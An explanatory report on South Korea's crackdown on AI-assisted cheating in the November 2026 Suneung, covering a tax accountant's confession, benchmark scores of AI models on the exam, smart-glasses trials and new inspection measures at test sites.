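# South Korea's crackdown on AI-assisted cheating in the November 2026 college entrance exam

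## What is the Suneung, and how was cheating on it handled before 2026?

The Suneung, formally the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), is South Korea's national college entrance exam. Candidates take it on a single Thursday in November, and their scores count towards university places for the academic year that starts the following March. Officials name each exam after that academic year, so the exam held on 19 November 2026 is the "2027 Suneung". Four days before it, the top scorer in the national tax accountant exam confessed to cheating with a hidden camera and generative AI (software such as ChatGPT, which can answer photographed questions). The government spent those four days tightening exam security. The existing rules dated largely from 2005 and were written with mobile phones in mind.

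### Who sits the exam and who runs it

A total of 551,864 people applied to take the November 2026 Suneung at 1,312 test centres, according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). Most were in their last year of high school. About 196,000, more than a third, were repeat candidates, who had finished school and wanted a better score. *올해 수능에 N수생 20만명 몰렸다… 23년 만에 최대치* (고, 2026) reports that this was the highest number in 23 years. Part of the reason may be that most optional subjects will be dropped in November 2027, so this was the last chance to take the version of the exam that repeat candidates had prepared for.

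The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE), a state-funded research institute, sets the exam. University professors write most of the questions and high-school teachers review them. Both groups sign non-disclosure agreements and work under guard at a closed site. The education ministry is responsible for the exam as a whole. Regional education offices run the test sites in ordinary schools, where teachers act as proctors, supervising the exam rooms and corridors. Choi Kyo-jin was education minister when the crackdown began. *‘수능 부정행위 시 10년간 응시 제한’ 법안 국회 교육위 통과* (오, 2026) reports that the vice minister, Choi Eun-ok, was acting minister by 2 December.

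The ministry reports to Prime Minister Han Seong-sook, who coordinates the cabinet, and President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025. Lee's Democratic Party holds a majority in the National Assembly, so it can change exam law without opposition votes. The main opposition party is the conservative People Power Party.

### The papers

Candidates who take every paper of the exam start at 8:40 a.m. and finish at 5:45 p.m.

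| Period | Subject | Time | Questions | Marks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean | 08:40–10:00 | 45 | 100 | Relative |
| 2 | Mathematics | 10:30–12:10 | 30 | 100 | Relative |
| 3 | English | 13:10–14:20 | 45 | 100 | Fixed thresholds |
| 4 | Korean history | 14:50–15:20 | 20 | 50 | Fixed thresholds |
| 4 | First inquiry subject | 15:35–16:05 | 20 | 50 | Relative |
| 4 | Second inquiry subject | 16:07–16:37 | 20 | 50 | Relative |
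| 5 | Second foreign language or Classical Chinese | 17:05–17:45 | 30 | 50 | Fixed thresholds |

"Inquiry" covers social studies, science and vocational subjects, and candidates may take up to two of these subjects. Korean history is the only compulsory subject, and skipping it invalidates a candidate's entire exam result. The English paper starts with a listening test, for which the authorities stop all take-offs and landings in the country. In 2026 the halt ran from 1:05 to 1:40 p.m.

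Every question is multiple choice except nine in mathematics, where the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999. Candidates mark their answers on a machine-read sheet and do not hand in their working. This makes marking fast and uniform, but a completed answer sheet for the Korean language paper is 45 digits, which do not show how the candidate reached each answer.

### How a few marks become a different university

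In Korean, mathematics and the inquiry subjects, what counts is a candidate's position relative to everyone else who took the paper. KICE converts raw marks into a standard score. For Korean and mathematics the basic formula is

standard score = 100 + 20 × (raw mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the marks spread. The inquiry subjects use 50 and 10 in place of 100 and 20. (KICE first adjusts marks in Korean and mathematics to allow for the different optional parts that candidates choose.) It also sorts candidates into nine grades. The top 4 percent receive grade 1, the next 7 percent grade 2, and so on down.

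Suppose, for example, that 450,000 people take the mathematics paper and their marks follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A candidate with 88 marks has a standard score of 128 and is in the top 8.1 percent. One more four-mark question raises the score to 132 and moves the candidate ahead of about 11,700 other people. A second puts the candidate in the top 3.6 percent, which raises the grade from 2 to 1. Universities then combine the results from several papers, each with its own weighting, and fill a fixed number of places from the top of the list, so two questions can easily decide which university or department a candidate enters.

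In English, by contrast, anyone with 90 marks or more gets grade 1, however many others do too. This removes the direct competition for grades, but a hard paper can still keep candidates from the top grade. In November 2025 only about 3 percent reached it. Han (2026) recalled in *Korea's college entrance exam captures global interest again* that native speakers abroad tried the questions on social media and the results went viral.

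Korean universities fill most of their places through early admission, which relies mainly on school records, essays and interviews, though many also require minimum Suneung grades. They fill the rest through regular admission, where the Suneung is the main factor. Jobs, social standing and even marriage can depend on which university a person attended, according to ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026).

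This is the background to President Lee's description of the exam as a symbol of fairness. Everyone who chooses a given subject takes the same paper at the same time, and machine marking keeps a candidate's identity from affecting the score. Early admission involves far more judgement, and many Koreans suspect that money and connections help there. Money also helps with the Suneung, since some families can pay for years of private tutoring and others cannot. The fairness in question is procedural, meaning that nobody gets answers on the day that the others do not have. AI-assisted cheating undermines this, and because the number of places is fixed, a candidate who cheats successfully pushes an honest one down the list.

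### The 2004 scandal and the rules that followed

In the November 2004 exam, groups of candidates passed answers to one another by mobile phone. The first cases came to light in the south-western city of Gwangju, and others emerged elsewhere as the investigation widened. Police searched text-message records held by the phone companies to find more of the candidates involved. The authorities cancelled the results of hundreds of candidates.

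Most of the security measures that candidates faced before 2026 date from the response. Starting with the November 2005 exam, the ministry banned phones and other electronic devices from the exam room, gave proctors handheld metal detectors and issued every candidate the same type of mechanical pencil. Candidates also had to copy a short printed sentence onto the answer sheet so that examiners could compare handwriting if they suspected an impostor. The National Assembly also wrote an exam ban into law.

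By 2026 the device rule covered smartphones, smartwatches, wireless earphones, smart glasses (glasses with a built-in camera, display or speaker) and all other electronic devices. Candidates who brought one had to hand it in before the first period. Keeping it was a violation even if they never switched it on. The rules on stationery were looser. Until the day before the November 2026 exam, candidates could bring their own black pencils, pencil leads, erasers, correction tape and the felt-tip pen for the answer sheet.

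The weak point was enforcement. Proctors may not search a candidate's belongings without consent, ABC News noted, so the rule depended largely on candidates handing over their devices voluntarily. Metal detectors help find a phone in a pocket, but they are less useful against an object that a candidate has good reason to wear.

Under the Higher Education Act, a candidate caught cheating loses the result of the entire exam, not just the paper concerned, and may not sit the Suneung the following year (조, 2026, *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과*). The government now wants a ten-year ban for serious cases. For minor violations, the ministry can cancel the result without imposing a ban.

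A one-year ban is harsher than it sounds, because somebody banned over the November 2026 exam would lose that result, miss the November 2027 exam and have to wait until November 2028 to try again. By then, former classmates could be well into a degree. But the ban is the same length for a candidate who copies a few answers from a neighbour as for one who plans for months and cheats on every paper. It may not do much to deter somebody who expects not to be caught and was perhaps going to resit anyway.

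### What proctors actually caught

Large-scale cheating like that of 2004 hardly appears in the recent figures. The education ministry gave the National Assembly's education committee its records for the five exams from November 2021 to November 2025, and the private education company Etoos analysed them. *아차 하는 순간 걸린다…최근 5년간 수능 부정행위 적발 1위는 ‘이 행동’* (김, 2026) reported the breakdown.

| Violation | Cases over five exams | Share |
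|---|---|---|
| Writing after the bell | 479 | 39.0% |
| Not handing in a banned item | 348 | 28.3% |
| Breaking the fourth-period rules | 286 | 23.3% |
| Keeping other forbidden items during a paper | 92 | 7.5% |
| Everything else | 24 | 2.0% |
| Total | 1,229 | |

That is about 246 cases a year, or roughly one candidate in 2,000. Etoos attributed most of them to carelessness rather than malice. The bell rule, for example, is easy to break by accident. It applies even if the proctor has not yet collected the answer sheets, and it also forbids candidates from continuing to fill in the table where they note down their answers to estimate their score before the official results arrive.

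Some candidates break the rules by accident in the fourth period because it covers up to three subjects in one sitting. Candidates must take their two inquiry subjects in the order they registered them, with only the current paper on the desk. A candidate who registered ethics first and physics second commits a violation by starting the physics paper in the ethics slot. Leaving a textbook in the desk drawer after the break is also a violation, although candidates may read it during the break.

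The 348 banned-item cases include phones and other electronics, but the offence is failing to hand the item in, so the figure doesn't show how many candidates forgot a phone in a coat and how many meant to use it. The remaining 24 cases must include any copying from a neighbour, impersonation or other offence outside the four named categories. That is about five cases a year in an exam that hundreds of thousands sit.

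Serious cheating may well have been rare, but these counts are not enough to show it. They include only what proctors noticed, and proctors could not search anyone without permission, so a candidate who kept a device hidden all day would not be counted.

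## What happened in the tax accountant exam, and why did it alarm the country?

South Korea licenses tax accountants through a two-round state exam run by the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, a public agency. In 2026, the multiple-choice first round took place in April and the written second round in July. A 34-year-old man earned the top overall score, answering 159 of the 160 first-round questions correctly and scoring 663 out of 800 in the second round. After the results came out, he posted his scores in an online community for tax accountants and wrote that he had passed by studying on his own. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026) traces the suspicion that he had cheated to that post.

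### Why the scores looked implausible

The first round has 40 questions in each of four subjects. He got full marks in three and missed one question in the fourth, public finance. One of the perfect scores was in introductory tax law, where the average candidate got 30.18 marks out of 100, according to 김 (2026), in *'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석, 경찰 출석⋯허리 숙이며 "수험생들 죄송*. That is about 12 of the 40 questions.

By a rough calculation that treats the questions as independent, a very well-prepared candidate with a 95 percent chance of answering each one correctly would get 159 or more out of 160 about once in 390 attempts. With a 99 percent chance on each question, the odds are slightly better than even. So an honest candidate could get this score, but only with near-total command of all four subjects. Licensed tax accountants and tax lawyers called the score "close to impossible", Jung reports, and suggested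 that he might have used smart glasses.

The second round was so hard that an average of 49.75 out of 100 was enough to pass. He averaged 82.875, and his total was 265 marks above the pass line. He scored highest in the two accounting papers, with 192 and 190 marks, and lower in the two tax law papers, with 114 and 167.

Scores like these are a good reason to check a result, but they can't show whether the candidate cheated, because an exceptional student and a cheat with good answers would hand in much the same answer sheet.

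### The confession and the police case

He denied cheating at first. On 13 November the exam agency said it had seen no sign of cheating in the exam records or the marking data, according to *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다* (이, 2026). The agency also asked the four proctors who had supervised him, two in each round, and none had noticed anything suspicious. He had sat close to them, in the middle of the second row in April and in the middle of the front row in July.

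Two days later, on Sunday 15 November, he confessed in a video on his lawyer's YouTube channel. He said he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, not smart glasses as had been guessed, then sent them to an AI system and read the answers on a smartphone. He also admitted using the same method in the first round of the separate certified public accountant exam. He explained that his own business had struggled after he left a company job, and that he wanted to make money and make his parents proud. Not knowing how long it would take to qualify had made him extremely anxious, he said. He withheld the technical details so that nobody could copy them, and sent a written confession to the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency, which opened a formal investigation the same day.

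The law on tax accountants voids the result of anyone who cheats and bars them from the exam for five years, compared with one year for the Suneung. The agency said it would wait for the police investigation before deciding what to do.

Police questioned him as a suspect on 17 November. He bowed to the reporters outside, apologised to other candidates and promised to tell investigators the truth. But *‘AI 부정행위’ 세무사 수석 합격자, 장비 훼손으로 시연 못 해* (김, 2026) reports that he could not demonstrate the method to investigators because the equipment was damaged. He maintained that he had acted alone.

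Police applied for a warrant to arrest him on 26 November, on charges that included obstruction of official duties. They reportedly cited the seriousness of the case, the risk that he would flee and the damaged devices, which they took as a sign that he might destroy evidence (김, 2026, *'세무사 수석', 구속영장 신청…"증거인멸·도주 우려 있다*). Prosecutors agreed and took the request to court on 30 November.

A judge at the Seoul Central District Court refused on 3 December to detain the exam's top scorer. The judge said it was hard to conclude that he would run away or destroy evidence, given his attitude to the investigation and the evidence police already had. The ruling has no bearing on whether he is guilty. His lawyer promised to explain the damage in a press release. *증거인멸 우려 적어" 세무사 수석, 구속 피했다…"수사기관에 섭섭* (김, 2026) also reports that a day earlier, another Seoul court ordered the detention of a candidate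 accused of trying to use AI in the essay tests of three universities.

By early December, police said they had established how he got a phone into both rounds of the tax accountant exam, so his own account was no longer the only evidence. He had not yet stood trial. The exam agency had apologised for failing to prevent the cheating and was preparing its own criminal complaint against him for obstruction of business. Other candidates had decided to sue the agency for damages.

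### Would anyone have noticed an ordinary score?

The timing, four days before the Suneung, contributed to the alarm. The method was also not specific to tax law, and it needed no leaked exam paper and, if his account is right, no accomplice. According to The Korea Times' *PM vows to mobilize all national capabilities to prevent AI cheating* (2026), the confession made people fear that others had already cheated unnoticed in other exams and that somebody would try it in the Suneung.

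People also inferred from the case that a candidate who copied just enough answers to pass comfortably might never attract attention. Four proctors and the agency's review had missed this candidate's cheating, and suspicion arose only because he published a score that strangers found too high to believe. Jung asked whether anyone would have found out if he had scored lower or kept quiet about it.

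This is hard to answer as a criticism of the supervision, because by his own account he cheated in three sittings and nobody stopped him. The argument also fits the incentives of a licensing exam. An average just above 49.75 earns the same licence as an average of 82.875, so a careful cheat has no reason to aim higher.

The Suneung is different because a few marks matter so much that a cheat would be tempted to score as high as possible. But it is also far bigger. If 450,000 people take the mathematics paper, about 18,000 get the top grade, and a cheat could be among them without standing out.

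One man's confession is good evidence that the method can work in a supervised exam room, but nothing here shows how many people have used it. If successful cheats leave no trace, a lack of known cases is not reassuring, but it isn't evidence of hidden ones either.

### Confessions and accusations online

This distinction was soon lost. Within a day of the confession, people online were alleging AI-assisted cheating in law school and medical admissions tests, the exams for customs brokers and appraisers, university transfer exams, a civil service exam and a recruitment test at the state power company. According to *경찰 "AI 부정행위 자백·의심글도 추적⋯중대한 범죄행위* (김, 2026), the accusers mostly argued that certain scores were too high, or that high scorers had reconstructed the questions from memory too accurately. These were weak grounds, since good candidates also get high scores and remember questions.

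On 16 November the National Police Agency set up a task force on exam cheating, with a hotline to the education ministry and other departments. Besides candidates, it would investigate people who made, supplied or sold equipment for cheating and people who shared or advertised methods. Police promised to start work as soon as they received a complaint, and to assign dedicated teams to organised cheating. They also promised to trace online confessions and other posts that raised suspicions, and to find out whether anyone had cheated.

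There were already several confessions to trace. One writer claimed to have cheated in the "24 Suneung" and won a place at a medical school in the Seoul area. Another claimed to have entered the civil service at grade 9, its lowest rank, by settling for a reasonable score, and to have helped three acquaintances pass. 김 (2026) noted in *난 욕심 안 부리고 9급 합격, 좋긴 하더라"…너도 나도 AI 부정행위 자백?* that nobody had established whether either writer had passed the exam they described.

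The civil service story fits the theory of the modest cheat closely, but it is weak evidence because it was a comment under the confession video that anyone could have written. The timing of the medical school story is a problem if the writer meant the exam for the 2024 academic year. That exam took place in November 2023, when the AI models available to the public were much weaker than those of 2026.

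On 17 November, police were looking into nine posts. Seven confessed to cheating, one announced a plan to cheat and one did neither (안, 2026, *나도 AI로 커닝했다” 자백글...경찰, 작성자 전격 내사 착수*). 이데일리's *나도 AI로 시험"…경찰, 부정행위 자백·예고글 등 13건 사실 확인 중* (2026) reported that the count was 13 a day later and that police said they would have baseless accusations taken down. By 23 November, the count had reached 19 (안, 2026, *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사*).

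Police had more posts to check, as would be expected after a week of heavy news coverage, whether or not any of the posts were true. By 7 December police had not announced that they had verified any of them. A high school in South Chungcheong province told parents on 6 December that a post about cheating with a high-tech device in its internal tests was false. Police still intended to keep investigating, according to 이 (2026), in *'내신냥이' 인증글에 학교 측 "허위 확인"…경찰은 수사 계속 방침*.

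### The accusation against the top LEET scorer

The most widely noticed accusation was against a 32-year-old dental student who got a perfect score in the 2026 Legal Education Eligibility Test (LEET), the entrance exam for South Korean law schools. The student had also missed only one question in the November 2025 Suneung, after doing poorly in earlier attempts. After the tax accountant's confession, people took another look at this improvement, and some alleged that the student had used AI. The Korea Times reported on 20 November that two lawyers had filed complaints accusing the student of obstruction of business and that Seoul police had opened an investigation.

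Apart from the scores, the accusers pointed to changed answers and an exam booklet with no working in it, according to a Straits Times report of 20 November. Neither is strong evidence, because candidates change answers in every exam and some people do much of the work in their heads.

The candidate denied cheating and offered to solve the Korean paper of the new Suneung in a livestream on 19 November, the day of the exam. The candidate did not appear at the studio and died that day. The death is not evidence of cheating. Police said they would continue the inquiry. At their request, the Seoul education office told the school where the candidate had sat the November 2025 Suneung to keep the question papers and answer sheets. Prime Minister Han ordered the education ministry to preserve every candidate's papers from that exam, according to Jung (2026), in *Man with perfect LEET score found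 dead amid AI cheating allegations*.

Prosecutors cannot charge someone who has died, which limits what police can do. The head of the National Office of Investigation, the police body in charge of criminal inquiries, said on 23 November that searches and other compulsory measures could be an abuse of power if the candidate had clearly acted alone, but that police could use them if there was an accomplice. The official said it was still unclear whether the candidate had used a device or had help (박, 2026, *'리트 만점자' 부정행위 의혹에…경찰 "공범 있다면 강제수사 가능*).

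Police searched the school on 26 November and obtained the candidate's paper from the November 2025 Suneung. They also searched the candidate's home and the family's home and took a phone, which they planned to examine with relatives present. The candidate's paper from an older Suneung, which had earned the candidate a place at another university, no longer existed. The Seoul police chief said on 30 November that, as he understood it, such papers are kept for only a year. That will make it hard to check any claim about an older exam, including the anonymous story about medical school.

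A reporter asked the chief whether the surviving paper showed meaningful signs of cheating, such as a lack of written working. He gave no finding and said police had to analyse it together with the other evidence (김, 2026, *'리트만점자' 서울대 합격 수능 시험지 확보⋯고대 합격 시험지는 폐기*).

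## How does AI-assisted cheating work, and how well can AI answer the exam?

AI-assisted cheating takes four steps. The candidate captures the question, usually as an image, and sends it out of the exam room. Software solves it, and the answer comes back to the candidate. If any step fails, the whole attempt fails, so the authorities need to block only one.

### Where each step leaves signs

To capture a question, a candidate needs a camera in the exam room with a clear view of the page. Staff can look for the camera before the exam and watch for suspicious behaviour during it, such as a candidate repeatedly holding the paper at an odd angle. If police seize the device later, it may still contain the images. Pictures of the page also miss what candidates hear in the listening test, which makes up 17 of the 45 English questions.

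Sending the image out transmits a signal that a proctor can't see or hear but detection equipment can pick up. However, a school and its surroundings also have plenty of signals unrelated to cheating. Phone companies' records may later show that a particular device was using the network near a test site during the exam. These records are better evidence that somebody used a phone than of what they used it for.

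The computer that solves the question can be anywhere in the world, so proctors can't control this step. The AI company holds the evidence in its usage records, which may include the time of a request, the account, the uploaded image and the answer. The government plans to check these records and telecommunications records, according to *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* (Jung, 2026).

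Finally, the candidate needs a nearby device to receive the answer. A proctor might hear a sound or notice the candidate repeatedly looking away from the paper. But this step is easy to miss on the Suneung, because the answer to most questions is a single digit from 1 to 5, which takes far less time to copy than an essay.

Some authorities abroad make candidates take off their glasses for inspection, while others cut internet access during the exam or seek limits on what AI services will do (안, 2026, *안경 벗기고 인터넷 끊고…AI 커닝에 달라진 세계 시험장*). Inspections affect only the candidates, but staff have to carry them out properly in every room. Although an internet shutdown doesn't depend on proctors' vigilance, it disrupts life for people who aren't taking the exam. Limits on AI services are less disruptive but require the companies' cooperation.

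### What changes when software does the solving

Cheating by phone or radio also involved getting questions out and answers in, but an accomplice outside the exam room had to solve the questions before time ran out. The phone cheating of 2004 only worked if somebody in the group was good at the subject. Few people could solve Korean, mathematics and physics questions in time, so a candidate who wanted help with every paper might have needed several experts. The candidate also had to find these people, perhaps pay them, and trust them to keep quiet.

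With generative AI, a candidate can use one service to get answers in every subject within seconds, without an accomplice. This makes cheating available to people who have no clever friends and could not afford an expert. It also makes investigations harder. In 2004, police could follow text messages from one candidate to the next, but catching a candidate who works alone doesn't lead to others.

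Another traditional check is to compare answer sheets, because two people who make the same unusual mistakes may well have shared answers. This is less useful if the software makes very few mistakes. But an AI service may store the question and the answer together, whereas a friend who solves a question in their head leaves no record.

### How leading models score

The broadest test on the November 2026 Suneung came from a computer science student at Soonchunhyang University, who gave the questions to a range of AI models as soon as they and the official answers were public. 이 (2026), in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, reported the totals. These are some of them:

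| Model | Developer | Score out of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 450 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 450 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 449.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 438 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 434.5 |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | LG AI Research | 414.7 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | 392.8 |
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT | 352.8 |

The top two models therefore got full marks in every subject. The student had the models answer all the optional parts of the Korean and mathematics papers and 17 inquiry subjects, far more than any candidate takes, and averaged the results to fit a 450-mark scale. The models received the questions as typed text, with figures and graphs attached as images, and had no search engine or calculator. The source does not mention a time limit or repeated attempts.

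LG's model, the best of the Korean ones, scored 98 in Korean, 100 in mathematics, 96 in English and 50 out of 50 in Korean history. Most of the marks it lost were in the inquiry subjects, where it scored 70.7 out of 100. The many diagrams and graphs in those papers may partly explain this. This was one person's unofficial test, and the same models may do better or worse in the apps most people use.

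Journalists who tried the apps got similar results from the best models. 김 (2026), in *"수능 풀어서 정답 알려줘" 챗GPT 시키자…3분 만에 국·영·수 풀어 '만점'*, reported that ChatGPT and Gemini answered the Korean, mathematics and English papers in just over three minutes and got full marks. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, uploaded the exam papers as files, with 28 English questions, leaving out the listening test, and 46 mathematics questions, including all three optional parts. A paid version of Claude got all 74 right, in under five minutes by its own estimate. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71.

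The free version of ChatGPT did worse in Jung's test. It answered all 28 English questions correctly in about ten seconds, but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions, getting two wrong and marking the other 12 as unconfirmed. 김 (2026), in *"아스트라 100점 vs 루나 83점"…수능 국어 푼 챗GPT, 오답 들여다보니*, found that OpenAI's top model got all 45 questions right on the Korean language exam, while a cheaper model built for speed missed seven and scored 83. The leading models can therefore ace the Suneung, but not every chatbot a candidate might use can do the same.

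Testing AI models on a new exam is more informative than testing them on old ones, because AI companies train their models on text from the internet, where old exams are widely available. 장 (2026) reported in *'국어 지문도 안 봤는데 다 맞혔다'…수능 문제 쉽게 푸는 AI, 1년 새 무슨 일이* that an AI model correctly answered four Korean questions from the November 2025 exam without seeing the passage they were about. The questions may have been in its training data, or the answer choices may have contained enough clues. Either way, a model's score on that exam today is not reliable evidence of how well it reads.

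Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in the most careful study, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*. They typed up the November 2025 mathematics paper within two hours of its release and gave it to 24 models that were already on the market. Each model had one attempt at each question in each format, with retries only after technical failures.

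With typed questions and Korean instructions, one model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex, got full marks. It took 72 minutes to answer all 46 questions, while candidates have 100 minutes for 30. Four models took longer than the 152 minutes that the researchers considered equivalent to the human time limit. One took more than nine hours, and its score fell from 82.6 to 12.5 when late answers were excluded. On average, the models earned 71 percent of the marks on the hardest questions, which are worth four marks each, and 93 percent or more on the easier ones.

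Pyeon and colleagues also tested images of the questions, which are closer to what a cheat would send. Most model families did worse with images than with typed text, although Google's did better. GPT-5 Codex again got full marks on the mathematics paper from images when the instructions were in Korean, but most of its competitors in 2025 could not get full marks in any format. By November 2026, several companies had models that could, and some finished in minutes.

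### The newspaper that built its own system

That study used clean images from the official file. A candidate in an exam room would have to rely on photographs, and the rest of the system would have to work too. The daily newspaper Hankook Ilbo tested the whole process outside an exam room in December 2026. A reporter without programming skills got a system working in about four hours, according to The Korea Times' *Recreating AI-assisted cheating* (2026). On the November 2025 papers, the system correctly answered 23 of 28 English reading questions in 10 minutes, but only 12 of 30 mathematics questions.

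English questions are worth two or three marks each, so five mistakes would lose a candidate 10 to 15 marks. A candidate who got the entire listening test right would finish with 85 to 90, just short of the top grade or barely in it. The mathematics result was worth 36 marks out of 100, too low for any serious candidate to want. It was still better than chance, since guessing on all 21 multiple-choice questions would produce about four correct answers.

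The newspaper's low score in mathematics must come from something about its cheap, improvised setup, such as the quality of the images or the choice of model. GPT-5 Codex had got full marks on the same mathematics paper a year earlier, and, as 장 noted, three AI systems got full marks in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder contest for high-school students. Somebody with more time or skill could probably get a higher score than the newspaper did.

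The four hours are the more worrying result, because until recently a candidate without technical skills would have needed another accomplice who had them. However, the test doesn't show that the reporter would have avoided detection, since no proctor was watching and nobody searched for the equipment.

### Smart glasses

Smart glasses combine several of the steps in one product that anybody can buy. They connect to a phone and give answers on a small display inside the lenses or through a speaker. They are legal, and people use them for things like directions and translation. One model with a display sells for 999,000 won (about $750) in South Korea.

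The tax accountant said he had not used them, but other candidates apparently had. The agency that runs his exam had detected five cases involving smart glasses in state qualification exams in 2026, according to data disclosed in October. Jung (2026) reported the figure in *AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds* and tried on a pair in an optical shop in Seoul. The glasses displayed correct answers to four questions from a mock mathematics paper within 10 seconds. At other times they failed to recognize a question or stopped responding.

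Longer trials produced very different results. On the day of the November 2026 Suneung, a reporter wearing glasses with a display scored 90 in mathematics in 15 minutes (채, 2026, *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득*). A YouTuber who said he got grade 6 or 7 of the nine grades in mathematics at school answered 25 of 30 questions correctly on a past paper in about 51 minutes while wearing AI glasses (김, 2026, *'수학 6~7등급' 유명 유튜버, AI 안경 쓰고 수능 풀었더니⋯충격적 결과*).

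In a third trial, reported in *AI 글래스 쓰고 국어영역 모의 수능 만점 기대한 결과*, 박 (2026) tried the new Korean paper with glasses that had a speaker but no display, and gave up after 50 minutes with six questions answered, all wrongly. The glasses struggled when a long passage and its questions were on different pages. The result reflects the limits of that product more than those of AI, since leading models got full marks on the same paper that week.

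The trials also suggested what a proctor might notice. 박 had to speak to the glasses, moved unnaturally to point the camera at the page and kept pushing the heavy frame back up. A colleague who played the proctor thought candidates at neighbouring desks would hear the whispering and the replies. The glasses with a display did not require speaking, but 채 describes an audible click whenever the camera took a picture. Jung noticed that the frames were thicker than those of ordinary glasses and that the lenses had a distinct reflection, but thought both would be harder to spot in a crowded exam room than in a shop.

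Proctors can also wrongly suspect honest candidates, many of whom need glasses to read the paper. The YouTuber worried that questioning one of them during the exam could lower their marks, and he concluded that staff should check glasses thoroughly before candidates enter the exam room.

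## What changed at the test sites, and what could the checks catch?

The education authorities had been preparing for smart glasses for about a month when the tax accountant confessed. He said he had used a miniature camera and a phone instead, so their plan focused on a device he did not need. Over the next few days, the government widened the plan. For example, it added the stickers over candidates' buttons two days before the exam.

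### What was already in the plan

On 15 October, KICE published its instructions for candidates, which named smart glasses as a banned item for the first time. Wearing them during the exam would bring the usual penalty of a void result and a one-year ban. Proctors could ask to examine anyone's glasses during a paper, and KICE warned that it might treat a refusal as serious cheating. *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효...다음해 응시자격도 정지* (박, 2026) reported that staff had caught a person wearing smart glasses at a TOEIC English test in May, and that the University of Seoul and Yonsei University had found candidates wearing them at essay tests in early October.

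Two weeks later, the education ministry promised dedicated staff and emergency contacts for each test site. It also said it would refer smart-glasses cases to the police, according to 서울신문's *수능 때 스마트안경 쓰면 3년간 시험 못 본다* (2026). At that point the ministry wanted a three-year exam ban, and the government proposed a ten-year ban after the confession.

President Lee gave his first public order on AI-assisted cheating on 5 November, two weeks before the exam. At a meeting with senior aides, he asked for a comprehensive plan covering exams run by the state, public bodies and schools (임, 2026, *'AI 부정행위' 불안 속 수능…현장단속서 사후추적까지 李정부 대응 시험대*). By 9 November the authorities had, for the first time, assigned monitors to watch for smart glasses at all 1,312 test sites (홍, 2026, *AI 스마트안경 부정행위 막으려... 전국 수능 시험장 1312곳에 전담요원 배치*). The Seoul education office trained all 239 of its monitors on 11 November, at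 a session where a company representative wore a pair of smart glasses.

### What the government added after the confession

The presidential office held an emergency meeting on 15 November, the day of the confession, and decided to investigate every suspected case of cheating in state qualification exams. Prime Minister Han met the ministries involved the next morning, set up a joint emergency team for the Suneung and asked the science ministry to consider cutting off public Wi-Fi at test sites.

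On 17 November, Han outlined the new checks to the cabinet in the morning and announced the full package to the public in the afternoon. That evening, Lee held a video meeting from a summit in Manila and told officials to find any gaps and fix them at once. The entire staff of the presidential office would stay on emergency duty until exam day, according to *李, 필리핀 현지서 '수능 비상 점검' 화상 회의 주재* (문, 2026).

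| Measure | Announced | Step of cheating it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on smart glasses by name, with checks during papers | 15 October | Capturing questions, receiving answers |
| Dedicated smart-glasses staff at each site | 29 October | Capturing questions, receiving answers |
| Public Wi-Fi shutdown | 16 November, as a proposal | Sending questions, receiving answers |
| Inspection of every candidate's glasses, collar and sleeves | 17 November | Capturing questions, receiving answers |
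| Stickers over clothing buttons | 17 November | Capturing questions |
| Bags in the corridor and emergency alerts to phones | 17 November | Sending questions, receiving answers |
| Checks for unusual wireless signals | 17 November | Sending questions, receiving answers |
| Metal detectors for candidates under suspicion | 17 November | Any step that needs a hidden device |

None of these measures targets the solving of the questions. For that step the government turned to the AI companies and their usage records.

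### The extra staff

About 75,000 people were already due to supervise the exam. Han announced roughly 8,400 more, including 1,800 smart-device specialists and 6,600 corridor proctors, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *韓총리 "수능 감독 인력 8400여명 추가 배치⋯스마트안경·소지품 전수검사"(종합)*. Yonhap gave the same figures in The Korea Times' *PM announces package of measures to prevent cheating on college entrance exam* (2026). The new staff would inspect devices, spot-check for phones that candidates had not handed in and look for unusual signals.

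That is an increase of about 11 percent. If the staff are spread evenly, each site gets five more people in the corridors and one or two specialists, which is about one specialist for every 300 applicants. The 1,800 specialists probably include the smart-glasses monitors the authorities assigned before the confession. If so, at least 1,312 of them were not new, and most of the increase after 15 November was in corridor proctors.

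The specialists could advise on a suspicious pair of glasses, but they couldn't inspect everyone. The two ordinary proctors in each room did most of the inspecting.

### Looking for the camera

Before the first period, every candidate had to take off their glasses and put them on the desk for a proctor to examine. Candidates also had to roll up both sleeves while proctors checked their collars and buttons for hidden cameras or other devices. Proctors would look at the glasses again in every period while candidates wore them, and would repeat the full inspection before the third period, after lunch.

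The stickers went over each button at the start of the first period. Officials asked candidates to leave them on until the end of the exam, and proctors would replace any that fell off. This was crude but sensible, because a sticker blocks a lens even if nobody notices it, while a proctor looking for a tiny camera has to know what to look for. Stickers on buttons do nothing about cameras hidden elsewhere, so the inspection still mattered.

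Candidates had to be in the room by 8:10, and the exam started at 8:40. On 16 November the education ministry had said that body searches of all candidates were unrealistic, partly because of the limited time before the exam. A day later, Vice Minister Choi Eun-ok said that half an hour was enough for the new inspection, 안 and 서 reported.

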